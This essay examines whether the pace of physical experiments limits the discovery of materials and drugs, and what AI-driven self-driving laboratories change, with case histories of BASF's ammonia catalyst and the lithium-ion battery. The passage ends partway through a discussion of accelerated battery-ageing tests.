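# Does the pace of physical experiments limit the discovery of materials, drugs and semiconductors, and does AI change that?

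## How discovery by experiment works, and the claim that experiments set its pace

Discovery by experiment is the search for a new material, drug or manufacturing process by making candidates and measuring whether they work. A candidate is an untested molecule, material or process setting that might work. Such searches produced industrial catalysts, batteries, LEDs, many medicines and the steps of chip manufacture. Many scientists and companies say that testing, rather than a shortage of ideas, has set the pace of these searches, and that artificial intelligence (AI) combined with laboratory robots can remove the limit.

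### The discovery cycle

Researchers propose a candidate, make it, measure it, and use the result to decide what to make next. In the automated version of this cycle, which King (2026) describes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a system makes a prediction, selects an experiment, physically carries it out, measures the result, learns from it and selects again. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, machines run them and the results guide the next choice. King uses the term only when choosing experiments and interpreting results are both part of the automated cycle, so a robot that works through a fixed list of samples is ordinary automation.

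A successful cycle produces something that works in the laboratory but is not yet a product. A material still has to go through scale-up, in which engineers work out how to make it reliably and in quantity in a factory. A drug still has to go through human trials. Phase 1 tests safety, Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit, and Phase 3 tests the benefit in larger groups.

These later stages are physical tests too, so the claim that experiments set the pace can mean either that the laboratory cycle is slow or that all physical testing is slow, including pilot plants and clinical trials. The difference matters because a faster laboratory robot does not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for a year.

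### Throughput and cycle time

Throughput is the number of experiments completed in a given time. Cycle time is the time from choosing one experiment to having the result that informs the next. A laboratory can have high throughput and still have a long cycle time.

*Combinatorial materials synthesis*, by Gregoire, Zhou and Haber, describes a method from the California Institute of Technology in which inkjet printers deposit mixtures of metal compounds on glass plates. Each plate holds more than 2,000 compositions, each in a square one millimetre across. Furnaces then bake up to 200 plates a day, or about 400,000 materials. But if a result points to an ingredient that is not already loaded in the printer, the next sample is slow to arrive. Despite the method's high output, Gregoire and colleagues rate it "poor" on latency, the time between a request for a new material and its delivery.

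Making samples quickly also achieves little if measuring them is slow. Researchers were already synthesising whole series of compositions at once in the mid-twentieth century, but the early gains were limited because they still measured the samples by hand, one at a time.

Experiments can run side by side only if none of them depends on another's result. A company with a fixed collection of compounds can test them all against one protein in parallel, given enough equipment. A chemist who uses each reaction's yield to choose the temperature of the next has to run the reactions one at a time. Between these extremes, overlapping experiments saves time but means starting some before the results of earlier ones are known. Wen, Zeitler and Rupnow (2023) measured this trade-off in simulation in *Search Strategies for Self-driving Laboratories with Pending Experiments*. They consider a robot that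 carries samples through four stations. If it starts a new sample whenever the first station falls free, it finishes nine experiments in the time that three would take one at a time, but it must begin the fourth experiment before the first has given its result.

To test how delayed results affect a search, Wen and colleagues fitted a model to 177 real experiments on electrically conductive coatings. They then ran search algorithms on the model to find the best coating, withholding each result for up to seven further experiments. The longer the delay, the more experiments the algorithms needed on average to reach the best value. Delay did not slow random search, which doesn't use earlier results. Wen and colleagues advise running expensive experiments in series and cheap ones in parallel. These results are averages over simulated runs, and the effect of delay in a real laboratory may be larger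 or smaller.

Better algorithms can recover part of the loss. The usual tool is Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past results and tests where it expects the most gain. In *Dynamic Batch Bayesian Optimization*, Azimi, Jalali and Fern (2011) noticed that several successive choices are sometimes almost independent, and wrote an algorithm that requests those experiments together and waits for results only when that helps. On eight benchmarks it ran substantially faster with little loss of quality. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) explains that when experiments take different lengths of time, software can avoid waiting for the slowest one in a batch by updating after each result instead of after the complete batch.

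None of this shortens the experiment itself. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, points out that cells need time to grow and reactions need time to finish, however good the automation is. Cycle time therefore has a minimum, but a laboratory can always increase throughput by adding machines.

### How much there is to search

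The case for more testing usually begins with the number of things that nobody has tested. For drugs, the figure in common use is 10^60 possible molecules. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in quantum chemistry, traces it to Bohacek and colleagues, who in 1996 counted structures of up to 30 atoms of carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and sulphur (hydrogen left out). Polishchuk, Madzhidov and Varnek (2013), in *Estimation of the size of drug-like chemical space based on GDB-17 data*, arrived at about 10^33. They took existing computer enumerations of small molecules, fitted a curve for how the number M grows with the number of atoms N,

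log M = 0.584 × N × log N + 0.356,

and extended it to 36 atoms, roughly where molecules stop meeting the usual rules of thumb for a drug that patients can swallow. Their figure allows larger molecules than Bohacek's and is still 27 orders of magnitude smaller, so most of the gap must come from which structures each method counts as realistic. Other estimates lie further apart still. Polishchuk and colleagues cite one of 10^23 by Ertl, while Morales Parra, Patarroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Size of Chemical Space with Assembly Theory*, get about 10^117 from a count based on how many joining steps a molecule requires. All of these are extrapolations. The firmest number is much smaller: *Enumeration of 166 Billion Organic Small Molecules* describes a database that actually lists 166.4 billion molecules, and it stops at 17 atoms.

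By comparison, the CAS registry, which records chemicals disclosed in the scientific literature and other sources, contains more than 290 million substances. These include substances of every kind, and most are of no interest as drugs.

Estimates of the number of possible inorganic compounds are smaller. Davies, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Screening of All Stoichiometric Inorganic Materials*, combined the first 103 elements in simple whole-number ratios and found over 4 trillion four-element possibilities. They discarded any whose electric charges did not balance, or whose most electron-attracting element did not carry the most negative charge, which left 32 billion. Park, Onwuli and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping inorganic crystal chemical space*, repeated the exercise but counted equivalent formulas such as MgO and Mg₂O₂ only once, and found about 2.9 billion plausible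 compositions of two to four elements. Both counts leave out most metal alloys, and Davies and colleagues call theirs a lower limit.

The same composition can also form different materials, because its atoms can pack in different ways. Parackal, Trybel and colleagues had 39 billion candidate structures to examine from two- and three-element compositions alone (*Screening 39 billion protostructures for materials discovery*, 2026).

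The list of known inorganic crystals is short by comparison. FIZ Karlsruhe's *ICSD News* reported 335,032 structures in its database in April 2026. Chemists have made fewer than that, because the database also includes theoretically calculated structures, according to FIZ Karlsruhe's *New ICSD Scientific Manual 2025* (2025).

A laboratory that tested 10,000 samples every day for ten years would test 36.5 million (10,000 × 365 × 10).

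| What one counts | Size | Share tested in ten years | Source of the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible inorganic compositions, two to four elements | 2.9 billion | 1 in 80 | Park and colleagues |
| Listed organic molecules of up to 17 atoms | 166.4 billion | 1 in 4,600 | *Enumeration of 166 Billion Organic Small Molecules* |
| Drug-like molecules, middle estimate | 10^33 | 1 in 3 × 10^25 | Polishchuk and colleagues |
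| Drug-like molecules, common estimate | 10^60 | 1 in 3 × 10^52 | *Position* |

For drug-like molecules, the uncertainty in the estimates hardly matters. Even a laboratory a thousand times faster could test practically none of the space, so discovery depends almost entirely on which molecules chemists choose to make. For inorganic materials, making 2.9 billion compositions at the printers' rate of 400,000 a day would take twenty years, which is long but imaginable. However, the printers are best suited to metal oxides, and they don't measure the samples they make. The calculation also allows only one recipe per composition, although temperature and processing affect the result too. Gregoire and colleagues estimate that the search for one target technology covers millions to billions of recipes, and that 10 to 10,000 materials a day gives meaningful coverage only after years or decades of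 steady operation. They offer this as one reason why the high-throughput laboratories of the 1990s disappointed people who had expected discoveries to rise in proportion to experiments.

A search succeeds when it finds one good candidate, so it doesn't have to cover the whole space, and choosing candidates better can replace a great many tests. Google DeepMind gives a small example from Stanford, where Gary Peltz was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two from the literature, and the company's AI agent, Co-Scientist, picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of his worked and two of the agent's did. Five drugs are too few to rank a human against a machine, but they do show that the size of a search space is weak evidence that testing is the limit, because it is equally good evidence for the value of choosing candidates well.

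### Coley's "execution gap"

Connor Coley, a chemical engineer at MIT who works on both the software and the hardware of automated chemistry, makes the strongest form of the claim that experiments set the pace of discovery. In *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* (2026), he writes that AI has sped up design, but that "the bottleneck to practical impact is not a lack of ideas". He thinks the bottleneck is the manual work of making and testing substances. Many molecules take months or years to synthesise. The molecules that AI scores highest often underperform when chemists make them, so a better score cannot replace the experiment. If every proposal has to go through a slow laboratory, more proposals only lengthen the queue. Coley calls the difference between what software can propose and what a laboratory can carry out the "execution gap".

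He doesn't think more robots like today's will close it. He worked on a project where a robotic platform made drug molecules by routes that AI had planned, and he says it worked only within narrow limits. Today's recipes leave out details that a chemist fills in without thinking, and machines still can't handle sticky powders and thick liquids. He proposes judging autonomous laboratories by how much faster they learn, through shorter loops and fewer dead ends, rather than by how many experiments they run.

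*Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026), on battery materials, also describes AI design as generating candidates far faster than traditional laboratories can evaluate them. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. A backlog would grow if testing were the limit, but it would also grow if AI produced many hypotheses that were not worth testing, and the survey answers cannot distinguish between these explanations.

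Supporters of the claim disagree about when it became true. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) presents the pace of one researcher at one bench, running one experiment at a time, as a constraint more than a century old. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) describes a shift in which physical experiments have come to take up most of the schedule because AI agents now plan quickly. If so, thinking and planning used to take a good part of the time, and slow experiments were not the only limit on the pace of discovery.

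### Three rival explanations

One rival explanation is that good ideas are scarce. Codreanu and colleagues cite economic research finding that ideas are getting harder to find. On this view, a laboratory with unlimited capacity would mostly test mediocre candidates faster.

Laboratory tests can also be poor predictors of how well a candidate will work in use. Drug researchers call a test's ability to predict this its predictive validity. In materials, Gregoire and colleagues point out that a catalyst or semiconductor is only one component of a device, and that the device's performance may depend as much on the interfaces between materials as on the materials themselves.

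The time may instead be spent on the steps after discovery. IFP's *Scaling Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025) states that a new material takes an average of 20 years to get from laboratory to deployment, but gives no source. Coley explicitly leaves clinical trials, which come after a drug is discovered, out of his argument.

### Amdahl's law

How much a faster laboratory would help depends on how much of the total time the laboratory takes up. The arithmetic comes from computing, where Gene Amdahl set it out in 1967 for machines that speed up only part of a program. If p is the share of the time that gets faster, and s is the factor by which that share speeds up, the whole job speeds up by

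S = 1/((1−p) + p/s).

Suppose half of a ten-year project is laboratory testing, and robots make that testing ten times faster. Testing then takes six months instead of five years, and the whole project takes five and a half years. The share of time spent on testing, p, is 0.5 and the testing speed-up, s, is 10, so the overall speed-up is S = 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even if testing took no time, the project would still take five years. The overall speed-up can never exceed 1/(1−p), a limit that *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies to human effort in work done with AI.

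Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the same formula to science as a whole. He supposes that AI could address perhaps 90% of what holds back pure mathematics, which would allow a tenfold gain. For commercial aviation he supposes only about 30%, because the rest is certification, factories and fleets, and this limits the gain to about 1.4 times. He chose these shares for illustration and did not measure them. He gives no share for drugs or materials, but notes that an AI system might design a promising drug in hours, while getting it through synthesis and animal testing to patients would still take years.

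The formula holds only if the rest of the work stays the same, and it may not. A laboratory with ten times the capacity might test ten times as many candidates and finish on the same date with a better one. A better candidate might fail less often in trials or be easier to manufacture, which would shorten stages that had not been automated. Duraisamy acknowledges that the proportions could change once AI passes some threshold. So the law gives a first estimate of the benefit of faster testing, and that estimate depends almost entirely on p.

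We can determine p only from the history of actual projects. For each one, from BASF's search for an ammonia catalyst in 1909 to a drug in a Phase 3 trial in 2026, we need to know how many candidates people tested, how long each cycle took, and what they were waiting for.

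## The ammonia catalyst: parallel testing at BASF from 1909

Ammonia is used to make nitrogen fertiliser and, by way of nitric acid, most explosives. In the early 1900s Germany imported much of its nitrogen as sodium nitrate from Chile, and chemists wanted to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air instead. Chemists had known of the reaction since the start of the nineteenth century, more than a hundred years before anyone ran it in a factory (Johnson, *Making Ammonia*, 2022).

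### What Haber had shown

One molecule of nitrogen combines with three of hydrogen to give two of ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

Ammonia also breaks down into nitrogen and hydrogen, and the yield stops rising once it breaks down as fast as it forms. High pressure moves this balance towards ammonia, because four volumes of those gases become two of ammonia. Low temperature does the same, because the reaction gives off heat, but a cold mixture reacts far too slowly to be useful. A catalyst, which speeds up a reaction without being used up, lets chemists work at a lower temperature, where the yield is higher.

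At first nobody knew where the equilibrium between nitrogen, hydrogen and ammonia lay. In 1900 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald offered BASF a process that passed nitrogen and hydrogen over hot iron wire at ordinary pressure, claiming a yield of several per cent. *The Haber-Bosch Heritage* (Appl, 1997) recounts that this was far more than the equilibrium allows. BASF found the error and Ostwald withdrew his patent application. Testing more catalysts would not have rescued his process, because at ordinary pressure even a small percentage of ammonia requires a temperature well below 300 °C, and no catalyst of the time worked at such temperatures.

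Fritz Haber, a physical chemist at Karlsruhe, made the first systematic measurements in 1904 and 1905 and later extended them to high pressure. Travis (2015), in *The Synthetic Nitrogen Industry in World War I*, reports that Haber calculated a mixture at 600 °C and 200 atmospheres could reach about 8 per cent ammonia. This was too little if the gas was used only once, so Haber condensed the ammonia and recirculated the remaining gas. His assistant Robert Le Rossignol built the apparatus. They tried manganese, iron, chromium and nickel as catalysts before finding that uranium and, in March 1909, osmium worked much better. On 2 July 1909 Alwin Mittasch, a BASF chemist, watched the apparatus make about two cubic centimetres of liquid ammonia a minute for about five hours.

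BASF put Carl Bosch in charge of turning Haber's ammonia synthesis into an industrial process. In his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method* (1932), Bosch explained why neither of Haber's best catalysts, osmium and uranium, suited industrial use. The world's supply of osmium was a few kilograms, and the finely divided metal turned into a vapour on contact with air. BASF could buy uranium in some quantity, but traces of oxygen and water spoiled it.

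### The search

Mittasch led the search for a replacement. His colleague Georg Stern designed a small high-pressure reactor that held about two grams of catalyst in a removable cartridge, so a chemist could change samples without rebuilding the reactor. Bosch recalled 24 of these reactors running day and night for years, while Travis says 30 were made.

Appl counts more than 2,500 different formulas in 6,500 runs "until 1910", which is two or three runs per formula. Testing continued until 1922, and by then the total had reached about 20,000.

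These figures give a rough time per run. If the 6,500 runs took from July 1909 to the end of 1910, BASF completed about 12 a day, and each of 24 reactors finished one every two days. At that rate, one reactor would have needed 36 years. If Appl means the beginning of 1910, the rate was about 36 a day and each run took about 16 hours. Both estimates assume that all the reactors were in use from the start, which is unlikely, so the typical run may have been shorter.

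The chemists had reasons for choosing the samples they tested. Mittasch had previously worked on nitrides, compounds of nitrogen with a metal. According to the biographical article *Mittasch, Alwin*, he assumed that the catalyst briefly formed a nitride during the reaction, and he remembered that nitrides form best when certain stable oxides are present, so he had a reason to try metals mixed with oxides. Bosch had a weaker reason for favouring iron. He thought it might be a good catalyst because its emission spectrum, the pattern of light that the hot element gives off, was complicated.

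In November 1909, about four months into the search, a sample of magnetite, an iron oxide ore, from Gällivare in Sweden gave exceptionally good yields. Other magnetites had failed completely. Since all magnetites are mostly the same iron oxide, Mittasch concluded that impurities in the Swedish ore made the difference, and he began adding substances to iron to find out which ones improved the catalyst. Chemists now call such additives promoters. BASF's first patent on mixed catalysts dates from 9 January 1910, and by 1911 the group had a formula good enough for industry: iron with a few per cent of alumina (aluminium oxide) and a little potassium.

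So only part of the search could run in parallel. Two dozen reactors could test unrelated samples at the same time, but nobody could plan the trials of additives until they knew the ore's result. Wide testing made a lucky sample likely, but a chemist had to recognize that the other ores' failures were as important to the explanation as this one's success.

The Gällivare ore may also have kept Mittasch from being misled by tests of single additives, because it was a natural mixture and showed early on that some combination worked. *Ammonia synthesis process and catalyst*, a US patent application of 1928, states that very few of the proposed promoters bring any practical advantage when added to pure iron one at a time. A search confined to iron plus a single additive would have recorded mostly failures.

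### Why nobody could have calculated the answer

Haber's thermodynamics gave the highest possible yield at each temperature and pressure, so BASF knew which conditions to test and how good a result to hope for. The thermodynamics did not show which solid would make the reaction fast, because speed depends on what happens to molecules at the catalyst's surface, which chemists in 1909 could not observe.

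Haber wrote to Mittasch that the function of the promoters was "enigmatic", given how poorly iron performed without them (Sandoval-Díaz, Blume and colleagues, 2025, *Decoding technical multi-promoted ammonia synthesis catalysts*). After the tests, BASF arrived at a partial explanation that was close to the truth. One of its patents, from April 1910, described the additives as forming a fine skeleton that kept the iron surface from deteriorating.

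It took most of a century to explain more fully how the catalyst works. The slow step is splitting the nitrogen molecule on the iron surface. Appl describes the alumina as a spacer that stops the small pieces of iron from fusing together. The potassium passes electrons to the iron, which weakens the bond within the nitrogen molecule. It also helps ammonia leave the surface, making room for more.

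Even this account leaves out much of what happens in an industrial catalyst, because researchers worked it out largely on clean single crystals of iron. Sandoval-Díaz and colleagues used an electron microscope to watch a commercial catalyst while they heated it in hydrogen and nitrogen. The catalyst goes into the reactor as iron oxide and becomes active only as the hydrogen removes the oxygen. The active catalyst is porous iron with mobile potassium compounds on its surface, held together by cement-like phases containing aluminium, silicon, calcium and iron oxides. To predict Mittasch's formula, a theorist would have had to predict this structure, which forms only in the hot reactor.

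### From catalyst to factory

The catalyst was one of three problems that Bosch listed at the start. BASF also needed cheap, pure hydrogen and nitrogen, and a reactor that could hold hot gas at high pressure. Bosch's teams worked on all three at once.

Reactor failures nearly stopped the project. In 1910 Bosch's engineers built two larger steel tubes for a production trial and put them inside a reinforced concrete chamber as a precaution. Both burst after 80 hours. Bosch remarked that if the tubes had held osmium, the world's supply would have been lost. He had begun his career as a metallurgist, and when he examined the steel under a microscope he found that hydrogen had entered the metal and removed the carbon that gave it strength. This reaction formed methane, and the pressure of the gas cracked the steel from within.

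Every carbon steel that BASF tested failed in the same way sooner or later. In February 1911 Bosch avoided the problem by giving the reactor two walls. A thin inner lining of soft iron kept the gas in, while a strong outer shell carried the pressure. Hydrogen still seeped through the lining, but grooves and small drilled holes let it escape before it could build up pressure and attack the shell. A test on 5 March 1911 with a reactor four metres high went well enough for BASF to order a full-size plant.

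Burners heated the early reactors from outside, and the hot shells buckled and cracked, causing explosions until the engineers moved the heating inside. Existing compressors leaked and could run for no more than half a day at a time, and BASF spent years developing machines that could run for six months. The company turned to water gas for hydrogen, a mixture of hydrogen and carbon monoxide made from steam and hot coke. It first separated the hydrogen by cooling the mixture until the other gases liquefied, then developed a cheaper catalytic process, which it patented in 1912.

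| Work | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an industrial catalyst | July 1909 to about the start of 1911 | about 18 months |
| Making a reactor that resisted hydrogen | 1910 to February 1911 | 14 months at most |
| Developing the hydrogen supply | 1909 to 1912 | about three years |
| Equipping the plant at Oppau | September 1912 to September 1913 | one year |

Production at Oppau, near BASF's main works in Ludwigshafen, began on 9 September 1913 at 20 tons a day. That was 50 months after Mittasch watched Haber's apparatus. The last 30 of those months came after the successful reactor test, when BASF already had the catalyst.

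The stages of the project overlapped, so Amdahl's law in its simple form, which assumes that stages follow one another, would overstate the time a faster catalyst search could have saved. If Mittasch had found his formula in the first week, Bosch might have burst his tubes a few months earlier, but he would still have had to solve the hydrogen problem, build the compressors and equip the plant. With a single test reactor, the catalyst search would have delayed the factory by decades. Two dozen reactors were enough to prevent catalyst testing from delaying the plant.

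### Why the small test was enough

The test had high predictive validity because Stern's reactor exposed each two-gram sample to the same gases as a factory catalyst, at a similar temperature and pressure, and the chemists measured ammonia, the product BASF wanted. The best evidence for this is that the formula chosen in these tests remained the basis of the industrial catalyst.

The laboratory tests did not match factory conditions perfectly. The laboratory used pure hydrogen from electrolysis, while the factory's hydrogen was made from coke and carried carbon monoxide, which poisons iron catalysts. BASF dealt with this by cleaning the factory's gas, in effect making the factory more like the test. The small reactors predicted the catalyst's performance very well, but they did not reveal that hydrogen would destroy a large reactor, because air cooling kept their outer walls safe and the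 mechanical stress inside them was slight.

Results also came soon enough to guide the next choice, although Bosch recalled that the individual tests "all took a very long time", because BASF had to know whether a catalyst would stay active. Given the number of runs, most samples cannot have been tested for months. The group probably dismissed poor candidates quickly and kept testing only the promising ones, though Bosch does not describe this. Even the longest tests covered only part of a catalyst's useful life, which is now seven to ten years according to Sandoval-Díaz and colleagues. BASF accepted that uncertainty, which was tolerable because a factory can replace a worn-out catalyst.

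### What further searching has added

After the first 6,500 tests, BASF ran about 13,500 more, two thirds of the 20,000 total. Appl credits the programme after 1911 with one further result, that adding calcium gave some improvement. Those tests were also meant to make sure that BASF had not missed a better composition, but the return on each experiment had plainly fallen.

Manufacturers still use a close relative of Mittasch's catalyst. *A spin promotion effect in catalytic ammonia synthesis* calls the current commercial version "quite similar" to his, and Appl wrote in 1997 that producers still made it by melting Swedish magnetite with the promoters. In 1984, however, the British company ICI introduced a version with cobalt that was about twice as active for a given volume. In 1986 Liu Huazhang started from wüstite, an iron oxide with less oxygen than magnetite. *Influence of Magnesium Oxide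 on the Structure and Catalytic Activity* describes the resulting catalysts as more active and more stable, but the evidence on stability conflicts. Topsoe's *Optimization of time proven catalyst boosts conversion and efficiency* reports ageing tests in which wüstite-based material lost 30 per cent of its activity and magnetite-based material only 10 per cent, though Topsoe sells its own catalysts.

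The largest gain in activity came from using ruthenium instead of iron. In 1990 the engineering company Kellogg introduced a ruthenium catalyst that it claimed was 10 to 20 times as active as iron. It did not displace iron, mainly because ruthenium is so expensive. BASF had already shown that a cheap catalyst worked, so a better one had to perform well enough to justify its price.

Wüstite is a reason to doubt that Mittasch came close to the best possible catalyst. It contains the same two elements as magnetite and works with much the same promoters, yet nobody used it until 64 years after BASF's programme ended. Even a large number of tests covers only the variables that chemists think to change.

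The remaining goal is a catalyst that works at much lower temperature and pressure. Appl estimates that eliminating the extra compression would require one active well below 300 °C. Running the classic catalyst at only 35 to 45 bar is possible in principle, but a plant making 1,350 tons of ammonia a day would need about 1,300 tons of it. Laboratories can now test far faster than Mittasch could. BASF's *Pioneering thinker* describes parallel equipment at its subsidiary hte that speeds up catalyst searches by as much as 100 times compared with methods of a few years earlier. Even so, *Promotional Effect of Mn On NH3 Synthesis Over Inverse Iron Catalyst*, published in 2026, calls the energy demand of the process an unresolved problem and iron the practical choice for large plants. Nobody knows whether a cheap low-temperature catalyst exists, so chemists may have failed to find one because they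 tested too few candidates, because they tested the wrong ones, or because there is none to find.

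## The lithium-ion battery: why new materials take decades to reach the market

BASF went from a laboratory demonstration to a working ammonia factory in 50 months. Most new materials are usually said to take 10 to 20 years or more. The lithium-ion battery is the standard example.

### Where the figure comes from

The figure became well known through the Materials Genome Initiative, a US government programme launched in 2011 to at least halve the time that new materials take to reach the market. Its founding paper, the National Science and Technology Council's *Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (2011), puts that time at about 10 to 20 years "from initial research to first use". The paper cites no source for that sentence, though it later quotes a 2008 National Research Council report that gives the same range. Its only worked example is the lithium-ion battery, for which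 it counts 20 years from a laboratory concept in the mid-1970s to wide use in the late 1990s. However, the range is for first use, and customers could already buy the battery in 1991, after about 15 years.

In *The Materials Genome Initiative*, a White House talk, Wadia (2012) showed a chart of eight materials that were slow to reach the market, including Teflon, Velcro, titanium and polycarbonate. The chart credits the examples to a 1995 magazine article by T. W. Eagar and M. King. Eight well-known cases cannot establish an average time to market, and faster ones are easy to find. Neodymium magnets, for example, went from discovery in 1984 to commercial production in 1986.

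The Initiative had therefore promised to halve a time that nobody had properly measured. Five years later, NIST's *Quantitative Benchmark for Time to Market (QBTM) for New Materials Innovation* (2016) acknowledged that there was still no consistent way to measure it. The report proposed counting from when someone sets out to find a material for a particular use until the finished product's first commercial application.

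Two studies measured the delays systematically. In *Beating the System*, an MIT thesis that Eagar supervised, Musso (2005) examined the 34 largest uses of seven common plastics. On average, a plastic entered one of these uses 8.5 years after its first commercial sale, with a range of 0 to 27 years. The longest delay was for polystyrene in cassettes, and the compact cassette did not exist until the 1960s. Musso attributes most delays to technical shortcomings of the plastics and to obstacles among the companies that had to process and adopt them. High prices and competing materials mattered much less.

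Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, examined 13 technologies, from cars to solar panels. They ended each timeline when the number in use reached 20 per cent of its peak. For technologies that are still spreading, they used the latest number as the peak, so the end date moves later as sales grow. They started the lithium-ion battery's timeline in 1979, which leaves out the first lithium cells of the 1970s.

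| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council | Initial research | First use | 10 to 20 years |
| Musso | First sale of the plastic | Entry into a major use | 8.5 years on average |
| Gross and colleagues | First laboratory test | 20 per cent of peak use | 32 years (median) |

Both studies left out failures, so they cannot show how long a typical new material takes to reach the market or how many never do. Delays of decades are common among successful materials, but "20 years" is not a measured average. The totals also don't show what people were waiting for during that time. Finding that out requires following one material through each step.

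### The first lithium cell

A battery cell has a negative electrode (the anode) and a positive electrode (the cathode). A thin separator stops the electrodes from touching, and an electrolyte lets charged atoms called ions move between them. During discharge, electrons leave the anode and travel through the outside circuit to the cathode, while ions cross the electrolyte to balance the charge. Charging reverses the process.

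Lithium is the lightest metal and gives up electrons readily, so it allows a light battery with a high voltage. It also reacts with water, which rules out the usual water-based electrolytes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2019* (2019) describes how William Harris tested other solvents for his 1958 doctoral thesis and found that propylene carbonate looked suitable.

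The cathode had to be a solid that could take in and release lithium ions many times without falling apart. Titanium disulfide is made of layers with gaps between them, and in 1965 Walter Rüdorff showed that lithium fits into the gaps. It took another eight years for anyone to propose such materials as battery electrodes. M. Stanley Whittingham, at the oil company Exxon, did so in 1973 and demonstrated a working rechargeable cell of about 2.5 volts in 1976.

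Whittingham used lithium metal as the anode. Each time the cell charges, lithium settles back onto the metal, and some of it grows into needles called dendrites. If a needle pierces the separator and reaches the cathode, it short-circuits the cell and can start a fire. Exxon built cells of up to 45 watt-hours but could not solve this problem, and commercial development more or less stopped. The company also tried a lithium-aluminium alloy, which avoided dendrites but wore out sooner, according to *History of the lithium-ion battery*. Three later batteries with lithium-metal anodes reached the market and then failed.

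The titanium disulfide itself worked well, going through 1,100 shallow cycles in one test without significant loss. If Exxon had made it faster, the company would only have run into the dendrite problem sooner.

### The search for a matching pair

The solution was to avoid lithium metal and use two electrodes that can both store lithium ions, which move back and forth between them. Rüdorff had demonstrated this principle in 1938 with other ions and two graphite electrodes, so the idea was about forty years old. But any other anode gives a lower voltage than lithium metal, so the design needed a higher-voltage cathode to compensate.

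John Goodenough's group at Oxford found such a cathode, lithium cobalt oxide, in 1979 and 1980. It has layers like those of titanium disulfide, with oxygen in place of sulphur. Goodenough reasoned that because oxygen is a smaller atom and attracts electrons more strongly, the cathode would release more energy when it took up lithium, which would raise the voltage. The group measured 4 to 5 volts against lithium metal. Because this reasoning had narrowed the search, they did not need to test thousands of compounds.

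Graphite was an obvious choice for the anode because it can hold one lithium ion for every six carbon atoms. Rachid Yazami demonstrated a graphite anode in 1980, according to Imperial College London's *It's not easy being green*. But in the usual liquid electrolytes, solvent molecules entered the graphite along with the lithium and split its layers apart.

Akira Yoshino, of the Japanese chemical company Asahi Kasei, began working on rechargeable batteries in 1981. By 1983 he had combined Goodenough's cathode with an anode of polyacetylene, a plastic that conducts electricity, in a prototype, according to his biography in the Nobel Prize's *The Future of Life* (2025). He then tried carbon fibres and finally petroleum coke, a carbon-rich product of oil refining. Heat-treated coke contains small graphite-like crystals surrounded by disordered carbon, which seems to have protected the crystals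 from the solvent. Only certain grades of coke worked. Asahi Kasei applied for a patent on the new cell on 10 May 1985, according to Yoshino's slides, published by the Renewable Energy Institute (2011).

Graphite would have worked all along with a different solvent. Around 1991 researchers found that ethylene carbonate forms a thin film on graphite during charging that keeps the graphite layers from splitting. Chemists had mostly ignored this solvent because of its higher melting point. With graphite anodes, batteries soon stored about 400 watt-hours per litre, twice as much as the first commercial product.

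High-throughput testing would have been more likely to help here than at any other step in the battery's history. Testing twenty solvents with ten kinds of carbon takes only 200 experiments, and a laboratory that did this in 1980 might have found the right pair a decade earlier. But the solvents would have had to include ethylene carbonate, which most chemists had a reason to leave out.

### From prototype to product

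Yoshino still had to show that his cell was safe. In the summer of 1986 he tested it at an Asahi Kasei explosives plant, using a remote-controlled device that dropped a weight on the cells. Cells with lithium-metal anodes reacted violently, while his were damaged but did not burn or explode. The test was quick, and Yoshino ran it about a year after the patent application.

The battery took another five years to go on sale, in Japan in 1991 (Yoshino, 2019, *Brief History and Future of the Lithium-Ion Battery*). Sony made it, but accounts differ on how it came to do so. Asia Business Daily's *Asahi Kasei Struggles with Commercialization* reports that Asahi Kasei researchers demonstrated their prototypes to Sony. Sony's company history doesn't mention Asahi Kasei and describes six internal projects, which managers reviewed every month and eliminated one by one.

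Five years is not surprising for this stage. Imperial College London cites a US research centre's estimates that it takes one to two years to learn to make a new battery material repeatably, then two to five more to build a small battery from it and validate its performance, all before building a factory. Unlike Exxon, Sony could also be its own first customer, because it made camcorders, which needed lighter batteries.

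| Period | Years | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 to 1973 | 8 | The idea of using a known compound in a battery |
| 1973 to 1976 | 3 | A working cell |
| 1976 to 1980 | 4 | A cathode compound with a higher voltage |
| 1980 to 1985 | 5 | A matching anode |
| 1985 to 1986 | 1 | A safety result |
| 1986 to 1991 | 5 | A validated product, a factory and a customer |

Electric cars took longer still. The National Science and Technology Council noted in 2011 that carmakers had yet to adopt the battery fully.

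### Why ageing tests are slow

A battery loses capacity with use, and buyers need to know how quickly. Engineers measure its cycle life, the number of times it can charge and discharge before its capacity falls to a set level. That level is usually 80 per cent of the nominal capacity, according to *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025).

A cell that takes two hours to charge and two to discharge completes six cycles a day, so 1,000 cycles take five and a half months. Testing hundreds of cells side by side does not shorten that wait, and the wait starts again with each new design.

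Heating the cells speeds up ageing, but it does not speed up every reaction equally. The Arrhenius equation gives the rate k of a reaction at absolute temperature T:

k = A × e^(−E/RT)

Here E is the energy barrier the molecules must overcome, R is the gas constant and A is a constant for each reaction. Suppose two reactions damage a cell, one with a barrier of 50 kilojoules per mole and the other with 25. Warming the cell from 25 °C to 45 °C makes the first reaction 3.6 times as fast and the second only 1.9 times as fast. An engineer who assumes the hot test runs 3.6 times as fast as normal use will badly underestimate the second kind of damage.

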